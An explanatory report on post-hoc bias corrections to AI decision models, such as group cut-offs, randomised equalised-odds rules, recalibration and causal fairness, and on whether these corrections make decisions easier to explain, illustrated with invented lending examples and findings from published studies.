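# Post-hoc Bias Corrections and the Explainability of AI Decisions

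## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A post-hoc bias correction is a change to the scores or decisions of a trained AI model that reduces unequal treatment of groups without retraining the model. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use such models to help make decisions about people, and a model that learns from past records often reproduces the inequalities in them. Retraining costs money, and an organisation that bought its model from a supplier may be unable to do it, so some operators adjust the model's outputs instead. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out and understand why a system produced a given output. Researchers, consultants and software companies often say that corrections improve explainability and thereby increase trust.

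In an invented example, a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. It refuses a woman who scores 57. The bank then discovers that it lends to a far smaller share of women than of men, and that it turns away many women who would have repaid. It keeps the model (the base model) but lowers the cut-off for women to 55, which the law in its country allows. The base model together with the new cut-off is the corrected model. The woman applies again, scores 57 again and gets her loan. *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models*, Shahsavarifar's account of joint work by the consultancy EY and Microsoft, describes corrections of this kind, in which software searches for a separate cut-off for each group.

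The applicant will want to know why she fell short the first time, what she could have done about it, and why the same score was good enough later. *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, states that retail customers need clear, simple text they can act on. The loan officer will have a harder conversation with the man who scored 58 and didn't get a loan. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites US guidance that business staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs make no sense.

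The model's validator, who checks it independently of the people who built it, is less interested in either applicant. The validator wants the rule, the data behind the choice of 55, and some idea of how the cut-off will perform on next year's applicants. The regulator wants much the same, plus approval figures for each group and a record of who decided to intervene. According to FinRegLab (2023), a US research organisation, many people in the field fear that users who cannot tell whether a credit model relies on strong, intuitive and fair relationships will also struggle to find unfairness in it or check that it complies with the law.

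### The claim and who makes it

Some versions of the claim that corrections help with such questions are stronger than others. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, propose to make an existing model fairer through changes that are few and readable. They write that when the changes are readable, "each model change can be clearly explained to domain experts and stakeholders", which they expect to speed up audits and raise experts' trust. They also expect that keeping the changes few will preserve users' trust, and they support this point with a study of weather forecasts. They describe the changes that ordinary corrections make as "generally not traceable", so their claim applies to their own method and implies that most other corrections lack the same benefits.

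Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), of the lender Discover Financial Services, make a similar claim in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*. They say their corrections yield "explainable models", whereas corrections that reshape each group's whole distribution of scores transform the model, "making explainability difficult". By explainability they mean techniques that measure how much each input contributes to the output. This definition leaves open whether an applicant could follow the result.

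Practitioners make the claim more broadly. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), by Hsu, Chen and colleagues, most of them at LinkedIn, holds that corrections to a model's outputs offer "finer control and better explainability" than corrections built into training. An output correction typically has a few parameters with a plain meaning, such as a cut-off, which should make it easier for a company to explain the correction to its lawyers, product teams and users. This inference is plausible, but it comes from the descriptions of methods in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey by Max Hort and colleagues, and not from asking any lawyers or users. *AI Fairness* (2022), a guide by Bateni, Chan and Eitel-Porter written mainly at the consultancy Accenture, argues that if favourable treatment is built into a model, people may be unable to compare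 its scores across groups, regions or periods. It recommends keeping the model neutral, letting users adjust its outputs where the law permits, and recording every adjustment. This argument is also based on how the methods are designed, and Accenture advises companies on such designs.

Sellers of causal-modelling software go further. causaLens' *Can AI be Fair?* describes causal models as "highly explainable and transparent" and says a bank can use them to tell applicants why it refused their loans. The page supports this with a toy diagram of mortgage lending and no study of applicants. It is also mostly about models that experts design to be causal from the start, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a causal correction would make an opaque model built by someone else explainable.

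Some of the support for the claim looks weaker on inspection. In *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues (2025) say that output corrections "enhance interpretability", and they cite three references, including a survey by Simon Caton and Christian Haas. But in the preprint of that survey, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) warn that changing a model's data or outputs "can mean models are less interpretable". The three references are cited together for a list of four advantages, so the support for interpretability may come from one of the other two.

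Part of the trouble is that these writers use "explain" for different things. The claim contains three propositions, and evidence for one of them does little for the others:

1. The corrected decision is easier to explain. This is about the output explanation, an account of why the system gave this person this score or decision.
2. The correction itself can be explained. A correction explanation states what the correction changed, for whom, by what rule and to what end.
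3. Stakeholders understand the explanations and trust the system for good reason. Understanding here means comprehension, which researchers can test with questions that have right answers. The trust has to be warranted, rising and falling with how well and how fairly the system works.

The bank's cut-off shows how these can differ. Anyone can state the rule "55 for women, 60 for men" in a sentence, so the correction is easy to explain, but it doesn't clarify why the applicant scored 57. A loan officer could also repeat the rule perfectly and still wrongly believe that it guarantees women and men equal approval rates.

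Official guidance separates the two kinds of explanation. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook based on guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, lists six types of explanation. A "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision, while a "fairness" explanation sets out the steps the organisation took to keep its decisions unbiased and whether it treated the person equitably. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, adds a complication by treating fair outcomes and fair explanations as partly independent. For example, a bank might equalise its approvals and still give one group worse explanations than another.

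### Bias and the measures of fairness

Papers on "post-hoc bias correction" use the word bias in two senses. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its expected value and the true value. *Increasing Information Extraction in Low-Signal Regimes via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) uses "post-hoc bias correction" in this sense, for a procedure that averages the error over many simulated experiments and subtracts that average from every estimate. Lenders and regulators are concerned with social bias, which *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2021) defines, following a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, as systematic and unfair discrimination against individuals or groups. A credit model can be unbiased in the statistical sense but still socially biased, for example if it underrates women and overrates men by amounts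 that cancel out.

A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, for which unequal treatment is legally restricted or considered wrong. Deleting the attribute from a model's inputs seldom prevents unequal results, because other inputs act as proxies for it. Caton and Haas list occupation and working hours as possible proxies for gender, and postcode as one for race. In the loan data that EY and Microsoft used, a standard model produced unequal results for women and men even though gender was not an input.

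We need a measure of how unequal the results are. Here, Ŷ = 1 means that an applicant is approved, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the bank approves the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G) is equal across groups.
- Equal opportunity holds when it approves the same share of those in each group who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G) is equal. This share is the true positive rate.
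- Equalised odds adds a condition to equal opportunity. The bank must also approve the same share of those who would *not* repay, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G), which is the false positive rate.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the invented bank, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay a loan.

| Share approved | Men, cut-off 60 | Women, cut-off 60 | Women, cut-off 55 | Women, cut-off 52 |
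|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants | 56 of 100 (56%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 47 of 100 (47%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| Of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Of those who would not | 8 of 40 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

With one cut-off for everybody, the bank fails all three measures. Lowering the women's cut-off to 55 achieves equal opportunity, at 80% for both groups, but leaves a gap of nine percentage points in overall approvals. A cut-off of 52 removes that gap, but women who would repay are then approved more often than men who would repay. Neither cut-off achieves equalised odds, because lowering it admits more women who will default as well as more who will repay. Franks and Miroshnikov also express the first row as the adverse impact ratio, which here rises from 0.54 to 0.84 and then to 1.

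So a woman who scores 53 gets a loan under demographic parity but is refused one under equal opportunity. Because the choice of measure decides her case, an explanation of the correction is incomplete unless it states which measure was chosen and why.

The lower two rows also require information that a real bank lacks. As Bateni and colleagues point out, a lender observes repayment only among the people it accepted. It has to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid, so any claim that it now treats good payers equally depends on that uncertain estimate. Demographic parity does not require this estimate, but it does not take repayment into account.

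### Correction before, during and after training

Developers can reduce bias at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to records from a poorly represented group. In-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing, the usual research term for what this report calls post-hoc correction, changes a finished model's scores or decisions. It is the least studied of the three. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* covers 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing; some used more than one.

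Engineers like post-processing because they can treat the model as a black box. Hsu and colleagues note that a team with little knowledge of the model's inner workings can attach a correction, compare the corrected model with the base model, and remove the correction again. Validators can also compare the decisions before and after correction. However, the operator must usually know each person's protected attribute at the moment of decision. The invented bank has to record who is a woman, and Shahsavarifar observes that such data may be unavailable, inappropriate or, in some fields, illegal to use. Franks and Miroshnikov design their corrections to avoid this requirement.

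*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) also objects that post-processing can produce new cut-offs for the same group whenever the operator moves the model to a new setting. This objection favors the rival in-processing method that the paper promotes, but it also matters for explanation. If the bank opens a branch in another region and recalculates the cut-offs, "55 for women" and every leaflet that states it can go out of date.

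### Two common forms of explanation

Most output explanations of a single decision take one of two forms. The first, feature attribution, divides a model's output into contributions from each input. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. There they divide a team's winnings among players who helped one another, and here the inputs take the place of the players. An input's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected score when that input is revealed, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

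Say that the bank's model has three inputs (income, existing debts and length of credit history) and that the average applicant scores 50. For the woman in the example, revealing her income first raises the expected score from 50 to 60, a gain of 10. Revealing her debts first lowers it to 39, and her income then brings it up to 53, a gain of 14. Income comes before debts in half of the six possible orders and after them in the other half, so its contribution is 12. By the same reckoning her debts contribute −11 when they come before income and −7 when they come after, or −9 on average. Her credit history adds 4 wherever it comes. The parts add up to her score:

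50 + 12 − 9 + 4 = 57

The sum is the same before and after the bank's correction, because the bank moved the cut-off and left the score alone.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in a person's circumstances that would have altered the decision. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally as the input x′ closest to x among all those for which the model's decision differs from its decision on x. The applicant's first refusal might have said, "If your debts had been £2,000 lower, we would have approved the loan." Unlike the attribution, a counterfactual changes with the correction. A woman who scores 53 is now two points short, while a man with the same score is still seven points short.

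Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn against confusing counterfactual explanations with counterfactual fairness. A model is counterfactually fair if it would have made the same decision about a person had that person belonged to another group. Testing this requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about the person, including income and debts.

Writers use "post-hoc" to describe explanations as well as corrections. The CFA Institute report uses it for methods that explain a complex model after it has produced its predictions, such as Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) applies it to methods for removing bias from models that process images and text together. These include fine-tuning, which falls outside post-hoc correction as defined above because it is further training. A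 post-hoc correction changes decisions but does not explain them, while a post-hoc explanation leaves them unchanged. For example, the bank could lower its cut-off for women without telling anyone, or send every applicant a Shapley breakdown without changing the cut-off.

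## How statistical corrections change a decision

The hypothetical bank corrected its model by changing a single number. Other corrections change more, and the way they work limits what the bank can later tell an applicant whose outcome they altered. The corrections in this section are all statistical, meaning they rely on observed relations between scores, groups and outcomes, without a causal theory.

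### Separate cut-offs for each group

With group cut-offs, the bank approves an applicant if her score R reaches t_G, the cut-off for her group G. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives a method for choosing the cut-offs. For equal opportunity, the method searches over target true positive rates. For each target, it finds the cut-off in each group that meets the target and adds up the loss from the resulting mistakes. It then picks the target with the lowest total loss. Choosing the cut-offs requires past records of scores, groups and outcomes, but to decide on a new applicant, the bank needs only her score and her protected attribute.

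The correction changes the outcome only for people who score between the old cut-off and the new one. At the invented bank, these are the women who score from 55 to 59. The bank can fully explain the change to each of them by saying that her score lies between the two cut-offs, which she can check herself. But this explanation depends on her sex, and the man who scored 58 gets a different decision.

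Some corrections that sound more elaborate also amount to using a different cut-off for each group. Reject-option classification relabels the predictions closest to the cut-off, where the model is least certain, as favourable for a disadvantaged group and unfavourable for everyone else. If it relabels scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the cut-off is in effect 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for everyone else.

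Someone still has to decide which group is disadvantaged, and a wrong choice can widen the gap between groups. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, built a replica of the early-warning system at a public college in Ontario, which predicts at enrolment whether a student will finish the programme. They then applied six post-hoc corrections to it. Their version of reject-option classification treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. This was international students, although the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, against 75.6% of domestic students. The correction moved these figures to 92.1% and 71.3%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to almost 21. One of the other five corrections went wrong in the same way. When the researchers identified the disadvantaged group from the observed gap instead of its size, the reject-option correction narrowed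 the gap.

A college that made this mistake could still have published a reassuring sentence, such as "we give borderline students from disadvantaged groups the benefit of the doubt", which describes the intended rule well enough. To find the error, a reader would need each group's approval figures before and after the correction.

### Drawing lots to equalise error rates

When scores are continuous, a separate cut-off for each group can always achieve equal opportunity. Equalised odds is harder because changing a group's cut-off changes both of the rates that must match across groups. For each group, these rates follow a curve that depends on how well the score separates people who would repay from people who would not. If the score does this better for one sex than the other, the curves for men and women differ. They may meet only where the bank approves everyone or no one, in which case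 no useful pair of cut-offs achieves equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues get round this by randomising some decisions.

Take another lender, whose model returns only yes or no. It approves 80% of the men who would repay and 70% of the women who would. Suppose the lender now approves each woman whom the model refuses with probability p. The true positive rate for women becomes 0.70 + 0.30p, which reaches 0.80 when p = 1/3. But the lender cannot tell which of the refused women would repay, so its lottery also lets in a third of those who would default. If the model wrongly approved 10% of such women before, the false positive rate for women is now

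0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40

Two women with identical applications can get different answers from this lender, and nothing in either application accounts for the difference.

The lottery also does not achieve equalised odds. If the model wrongly approves 10% of the men who would default, the false positive rates are now 10% for men and 40% for women. To equalise both the true and false positive rates, Hardt and colleagues let the lender draw lots over the model's approvals as well as its refusals, in either group. The lender then has four approval probabilities to set, one for each combination of group and model decision, and a standard optimisation finds the set with the lowest expected loss. With these figures, that solution would usually keep the model's original decisions for women and make the decisions for men less accurate. The lender would randomly refuse 9 in every 70 men whom the model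 approves, and approve 1 in every 70 whom it refuses. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%.

No woman benefits when a man loses his loan in the draw. He loses it because the lender had to make its predictions about men less accurate. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive, since the corrected model performs only as well as the base model does on its worst-served group, which gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for that group. That may be a good argument for the policy, but it does little to justify the decision to the man who lost his loan.

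When the base model produces a score, the rule has up to two cut-offs per group. The lender refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one, and decides at random in between. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) works through such a rule on American credit scores from 2003. White applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 each had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times more likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times more likely to default than the one with 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had at any score, and no black applicant had a 50% chance.

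Advising such applicants to raise their scores would be odd, because someone with a score of 25 could almost double it without improving their chance of approval. Small and colleagues propose replacing the steps with smooth curves, so that the chance of approval rises with the score without jumping. In their tests on the credit data and on a set of criminal risk scores, this kept the groups' error rates equal and preserved accuracy. Advice becomes meaningful again because a higher score now improves that chance, although a random draw still decides the outcome.

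*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the optimal choice of probabilities may not be unique. Two lenders with the same records and costs could then randomize decisions for different people, and each could truthfully call its rule optimal. The usual analysis also assumes that the operator knows everyone's true protected attribute. If a lender has recorded someone in the wrong group, it applies the wrong group's probabilities to that person.

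### Recalibrating scores by group

Recalibration is the best case for the claim that corrections make decisions easier to explain. A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the observed frequency of repayment in each of them:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and group g

A bank can correct its scores by sorting past applicants by group and original score, finding the share who repaid at each level, and replacing the original score with that share. A common technique, isotonic regression, does this without reversing the order of any two people in the same group. The bank needs each applicant's protected attribute when it decides, so that it can apply the right group's conversion.

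Suppose that women who scored 57 in the past repaid 65% of the time. The bank raises a new applicant's score from 57 to 65, and if this changes her outcome, the bank can cite the repayment evidence as the reason. The score also becomes easier to use. A loan officer no longer has to wonder whether a 70 means something different for men and women, because it now means a 70% chance of repayment for both, and a validator can test this against new records.

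The improvement is limited because the 70% describes a pool of people and doesn't explain why the model put this applicant in that pool. Calibration alone also doesn't guarantee a useful score. If 60% of men and 40% of women repay, a model that gives every man 60% and every woman 40% is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information about applicants except their sex.

It also conflicts with equal error rates. In one example, 150 men and 150 women apply for loans, and the model scores each applicant at either 80% or 20%. Both scores are exactly right in both groups. The bank approves everyone who scores 80%.

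| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 80% | 100, of whom 80 would repay | 50, of whom 40 would repay |
| Applicants with a score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 would repay | 100, of whom 20 would repay |
| All who would repay (the base rate) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Approved among those who would repay | 80 of 90 (89%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Approved among those who would not | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |

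The bank treats applicants with equal scores the same way, and the scores are calibrated, but a woman who would repay is much more likely to be turned away than a man who would. This happens because the base rates differ. A smaller share of women repay, so a calibrated model must give more of them low scores, including some who would have repaid.

A little algebra shows that this is not an accident of the example. Let p be the base rate in a group, x the average score of those who would repay, and y the average score of those who would not. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the group equals the base rate:

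px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

This gives y = 1.5(1 − x) for men, with p = 0.6, and y = 0.67(1 − x) for women, with p = 0.4. Both x and y can be the same for the two groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means that the model predicts perfectly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a result of this kind in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a parallel one for yes-or-no predictions. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, an operator has to give up at least one fairness criterion.

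In an example from real records, McConvey and colleagues calibrated their replica separately for domestic and international students. Among students who went on to fail or leave, the base model had wrongly predicted success for 37.4% of the domestic students and 41.3% of the international students. After calibration, these figures rose to 43.8% and 56.3%. The gap more than tripled, from 3.9 percentage points to 12.5, though the researchers write that it "widened slightly". Advisers at such a college contact only the students the system flags, so they never contact the struggling students it misses.

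The invented bank could keep its calibrated scores and equalise the error rates afterwards by setting separate cut-offs for men and women. The scores would still match actual repayment rates. But the bank would approve a woman with a 55% chance of repaying and refuse a man with a 58% chance, and it would have to justify that difference separately.

### Learned corrections that do not use the protected attribute

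Everything so far requires the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, developed a correction that avoids this. It adds a learned term T to the output of the base model:

f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's inputs, such as income and debts. For yes-or-no decisions, the method adds the correction to the log-odds, which keeps the resulting probability between 0% and 100%. If the base model gives an applicant a 57% chance of repaying and T adds 0.2 to her log-odds, her corrected chance is about 62%.

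The method chooses T by minimising the sum of two quantities:

average of d(f_base(x) + T(x), f_base(x)) + λ × L_fair(f_base + T)

The function d measures how far the corrected output is from the original, averaged over a set of people. L_fair measures how unequally the corrected model treats the groups, using demographic parity, equalised odds or any other measure the operator can quantify. The number λ sets the weight of L_fair relative to d. When λ is zero, the best choice is to leave the output unchanged, and as λ rises, the method allows larger changes to make the treatment of the groups more equal.

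The protected attribute is used only in L_fair, during training. Once the bank has fixed T, it can calculate T(x) from the inputs alone. The data used to compute d don't need group labels, or even known outcomes, so an operator with labels for only some of its customers can still use the method. In tests on several standard datasets, FRAPPÉ matched the balance of fairness and accuracy that retraining achieved, even when T was a simple linear formula and the base model was a neural network. On one dataset, computing the range of trade-offs took 12 minutes instead of 85.

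This convenience changes the reason the bank can give. A group cut-off treats two women with the same score identically, but FRAPPÉ may treat them differently because T depends on their other inputs. Ţifrea and colleagues examined T on a set of US census records, where the protected attribute was sex. They found that even among people of the same sex, the correction was strongly correlated with marital status and family relationship. At the bank, an unmarried woman might gain points that a married woman does not, and some unmarried men would gain them too. "We adjusted your score because women were at a disadvantage" would then be wrong for those men and incomplete for the women. A more accurate statement would list the inputs that raised the score. If T is linear, the bank can at least produce such a list, with a fixed number of points for each input, though it might struggle to justify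 giving points for being unmarried.

Franks and Miroshnikov, who also do without the protected attribute, limit the form of the correction so that existing attributions remain usable. They write the corrected model as

f_θ(x) = f_*(x) − (θ₀ + θ₁w₁(x) + … + θₘwₘ(x))

where f_* is the base model, the functions w are chosen in advance, and training sets only the weights θ. Shapley values are linear, which means that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. The lender can therefore compute the attributions for f_* and for each w once, and combine them for any choice of weights. It can compare dozens of corrected models of varying fairness without starting the calculation again each time. This matters to American lenders, who must tell refused applicants which factors counted against them.

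The functions w can be the base model's own attributions. In the earlier example, debts contributed −9 to the woman's score of 57. If the correction gives the debts attribution a weight of 1/3, it subtracts a third of −9, and her score becomes 60. A natural description is that her debts now count for a third less, although a fresh attribution for the corrected model could assign part of the change to income, because the effect of her debts depended on her income.

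Franks and Miroshnikov also use an unusual unfairness penalty. They assume that nobody has chosen a cut-off yet, so one of their measures averages the gap in approval rates over every possible cut-off. A lender could reduce this average and still have a noticeable gap at the cut-off it picks. An explanation of the correction should therefore give the approval rates at the cut-off in use.

A method from this year offers a simpler picture. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, take a weighted average of the base model and a simpler model:

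f_combined(x) = α(x) f_base(x) + (1 − α(x)) f_simple(x)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, so the corrected score always falls between the two models' scores, a limit that FRAPPÉ doesn't have. If the base model gives an applicant 57, the simple model gives her 67 and α is 0.7, her corrected score is 60. The bank could tell her that it consulted two models and used a score between theirs, which most people would find easy to picture.

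Whether this would be a good reason depends on the simple model. In the main version of the method, training adjusts the simple model so that the *blend* stays close to the base model and treats the groups more equally. The simple model does not have to predict repayment well by itself, so calling it a second opinion would overstate its role. The description fits better in a variant where the operator already has a separate, fairness-oriented model and only has to learn the weights. Zhao and Ng tested fairness and predictive performance on eight datasets, but they did not test explanations.

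### Who gets a different decision

Two corrections can produce equally good fairness figures while changing decisions about different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how often this happens. They trained a base model on each of five standard datasets, applied several bias-reduction methods tuned to reach similar accuracy and fairness, and compared whose decisions each method changed. Fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by every method. For demographic parity on a credit dataset, the figure was below 2%.

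This measure is strict, since a single eccentric method can push the overlap close to zero, and three of the five methods for demographic parity work before or during training. But the researchers also ran each method ten times and recorded how many people it changed on average and how many it changed in every run. These results separate post-hoc corrections from the rest:

| Method (for demographic parity) | US census: changed on average | US census: changed in every run | Dutch census: changed on average | Dutch census: changed in every run |
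|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group cut-offs (post-hoc) | 8.6% | 8.5% | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| Reject option (post-hoc) | 11.2% | 11.2% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Transformed training data | 11.7% | 2.4% | 25.8% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial training | 11.6% | 4.2% | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| Reductions (retraining) | 18.9% | 0.06% | 27.4% | 0.01% |

On these two datasets, the post-hoc corrections changed decisions for nearly the same people each time, while Reductions, which retrains the model under fairness constraints, changed almost no one's decision consistently. On a third dataset, of criminal risk records, Reductions was consistent too. Krco and colleagues also describe post-hoc corrections as changing fewer people's decisions, which is true of the best one on each dataset. But on the Dutch data, the reject option, a post-hoc correction, changed nearly half of all decisions, more than any other method.

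The methods also differed in whether they helped the disadvantaged group or held back the others. On the US census records, the reject option reached parity largely by accepting fewer men, and put about 9% of people in the favourable class. The method that transforms the training data reached similar fairness and accuracy with about 17% in that class. The choice of method could affect the result for someone near the borderline more than anything in their own record.

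In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) looked at a different source of variation. Training often involves random choices, such as which records to sample first. A number called the seed determines these choices, and changing it gives a slightly different model of about the same quality. The researchers trained ten models, changing only the seed, to predict the performance of American high-school students. The models mostly agreed about each student. After the researchers applied a fairness intervention to each model, the predictions remained consistent for about half of the students but became comparable to a coin flip for 20% of them, which the accuracy and fairness figures did not show.

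A fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that has one input and one cut-off. Without the requirement, a single cut-off makes the fewest errors. The requirement excludes that cut-off as too unfair, and the best remaining choices are two cut-offs, one on either side of it, that are equally accurate and equally fair. People who fall between these two get opposite answers depending on which is used, and there is no reason in the stated goals to prefer either.

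The 20% figure comes from Reductions, the retraining method that was so unstable in two columns of the table above, so it doesn't transfer directly to post-hoc corrections. Long and colleagues also tested the reject option on Brazilian exam records and found that disagreement rose sharply for about half of the people. Krco and colleagues had found the same correction perfectly stable. The results are compatible because Krco and colleagues applied it repeatedly to one fixed base model, whereas Long and colleagues started from a new base model each time. The correction always does the same thing to the same scores, but a small difference between base models can move a person into or out of the band of scores it relabels.

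Some of the rise in variation may also come from how it was measured. The reject option outputs a yes or no, while the base models output scores. If a person's score varies between 0.49 and 0.51, the measured variation is almost zero before the correction and the maximum possible after it, even though a cut-off at 0.5 would have split those decisions without the correction. Another method in the same experiment gave consistent decisions for 90% of people, so a large increase is not inevitable.

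Both studies are now three years old, and later work has extended the concern. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on whether fairness audits are reproducible, cites Cooper and colleagues, who found that a model's apparent fairness can be misleading when its individual predictions are arbitrary, and Ganesh and colleagues, who traced large swings in fairness measures to randomness in training. McConvey and colleagues reran one of their six corrections with 20 seeds and found that the results for each group hardly changed. However, group totals can stay the same even when the decisions for individuals change.

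They also show that a correction can improve the fairness figures by making more mistakes about both groups. One of their corrections, aimed at equalised odds between women and men, reduced the gap in true positive rates from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 and the gap in false positive rates from 15.5 to 10.3. But it also raised the share of struggling students whom the system wrongly expected to succeed, from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. The researchers call this kind of result "fairness theatre". Their data come from one college and a replica of its system, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but any operator that reports only the gaps could miss the same problem.

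### What the operator can tell the person

A good reason for a decision identifies something that affected the outcome and would affect it in the same way for anyone else in the same position. Group cut-offs meet this standard, whatever one thinks of the policy behind them, but a lottery does not. The lender in the earlier example can tell a woman why the model refused her, and that the lender approves one in three such women by lot, but it cannot give a reason why she was not chosen. An honest explanation has to include the odds. Telling her only that lower debts would have secured the loan would mislead her, because she would also have received it with the same debts and a different draw.

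Dependence on the seed is harder to notice. The bank trains one model and keeps it, so it gets the same answer every time it enters the same application. It can also produce an accurate feature attribution for that answer. For an applicant like those in Long and colleagues' 20%, however, another training run would have given the opposite answer, with an equally accurate attribution. The attribution explains how this model handled the application, but it leaves out that the result also depended on which model the bank had.

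Long and colleagues suggest averaging several models. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 corrected models were as consistent as the uncorrected models, and on the high-school data 17 were enough. The applicant's result then depends much less on luck. Averaging makes the reason for a decision more stable, but it also makes the system harder to inspect, because any explanation now has to describe the average of 17 or 30 models.

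Averaging doesn't settle which correction method to use, and the choice of method also determines who gains and who loses. Krco and colleagues propose that operators answer five questions before adopting a correction: how many people it affects, how many of them gain or lose, how it changes overall acceptance rates, which kinds of people it affects, and which subgroups still face unequal treatment. An operator with these answers could tell someone who lost out why it chose this correction over one that would have spared them, rather than only that the fairness figures improved.

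Even a stable and well-documented correction leaves unclear what kind of unfairness it removed. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations. In one, a lender's score combines a sign of reliability with a trait that only reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home, and the correction removes what amounts to profiling. In the other, the score measures only wealth, which determines who repays but differs between the groups, and the correction compensates one group for being poorer. Most people would want to know which of these the lender was doing, and many would approve of only one. Hardt and colleagues proved that the scores, groups and outcomes can be statistically identical in both situations, so the same correction follows in each. To tell them apart, the lender needs assumptions about what causes what.

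## Corrections based on causal models

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' two situations can use one to show which situation it believes it is in. For home language, it draws an arrow from group to language but none from language to repayment. For wealth, it draws arrows from group to wealth and from wealth to repayment. The lender needs outside knowledge to choose these arrows. The graph then determines how much of the gap between groups a causal correction removes.

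### Dividing a gap between groups

A mediator is a variable on a path from group to outcome, and a common cause, or confounder, is a variable that influences both. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses this distinction to divide an observed gap into parts. Let A be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the score. Y(a, M(b)) is the score people would get if A were a but their mediators had the values they would have if A were b.

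- The observed gap is E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0].
- The direct effect is E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. Group membership changes and the mediators stay put.
- The indirect effect is E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. Here only the mediators change.
- The spurious part is the observed gap minus the total effect, E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. It comes from common causes.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear model, but they may not in other models, because the effect of group membership can depend on the value of a mediator.

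Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the standard example. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) use records of 4,526 applicants, in which the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. In their analysis, sex made no difference among applicants to the same department. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, so the whole gap was indirect, caused by the choice of department.

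### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the formal definition of counterfactual fairness, under which changing a person's group would leave the prediction Ŷ unchanged:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's recorded characteristics, and U for background factors that group membership does not cause, such as talent or luck. To check the condition, the analyst infers U from what is known about the person, changes A in the model's equations, and then recalculates everything that depends on A.

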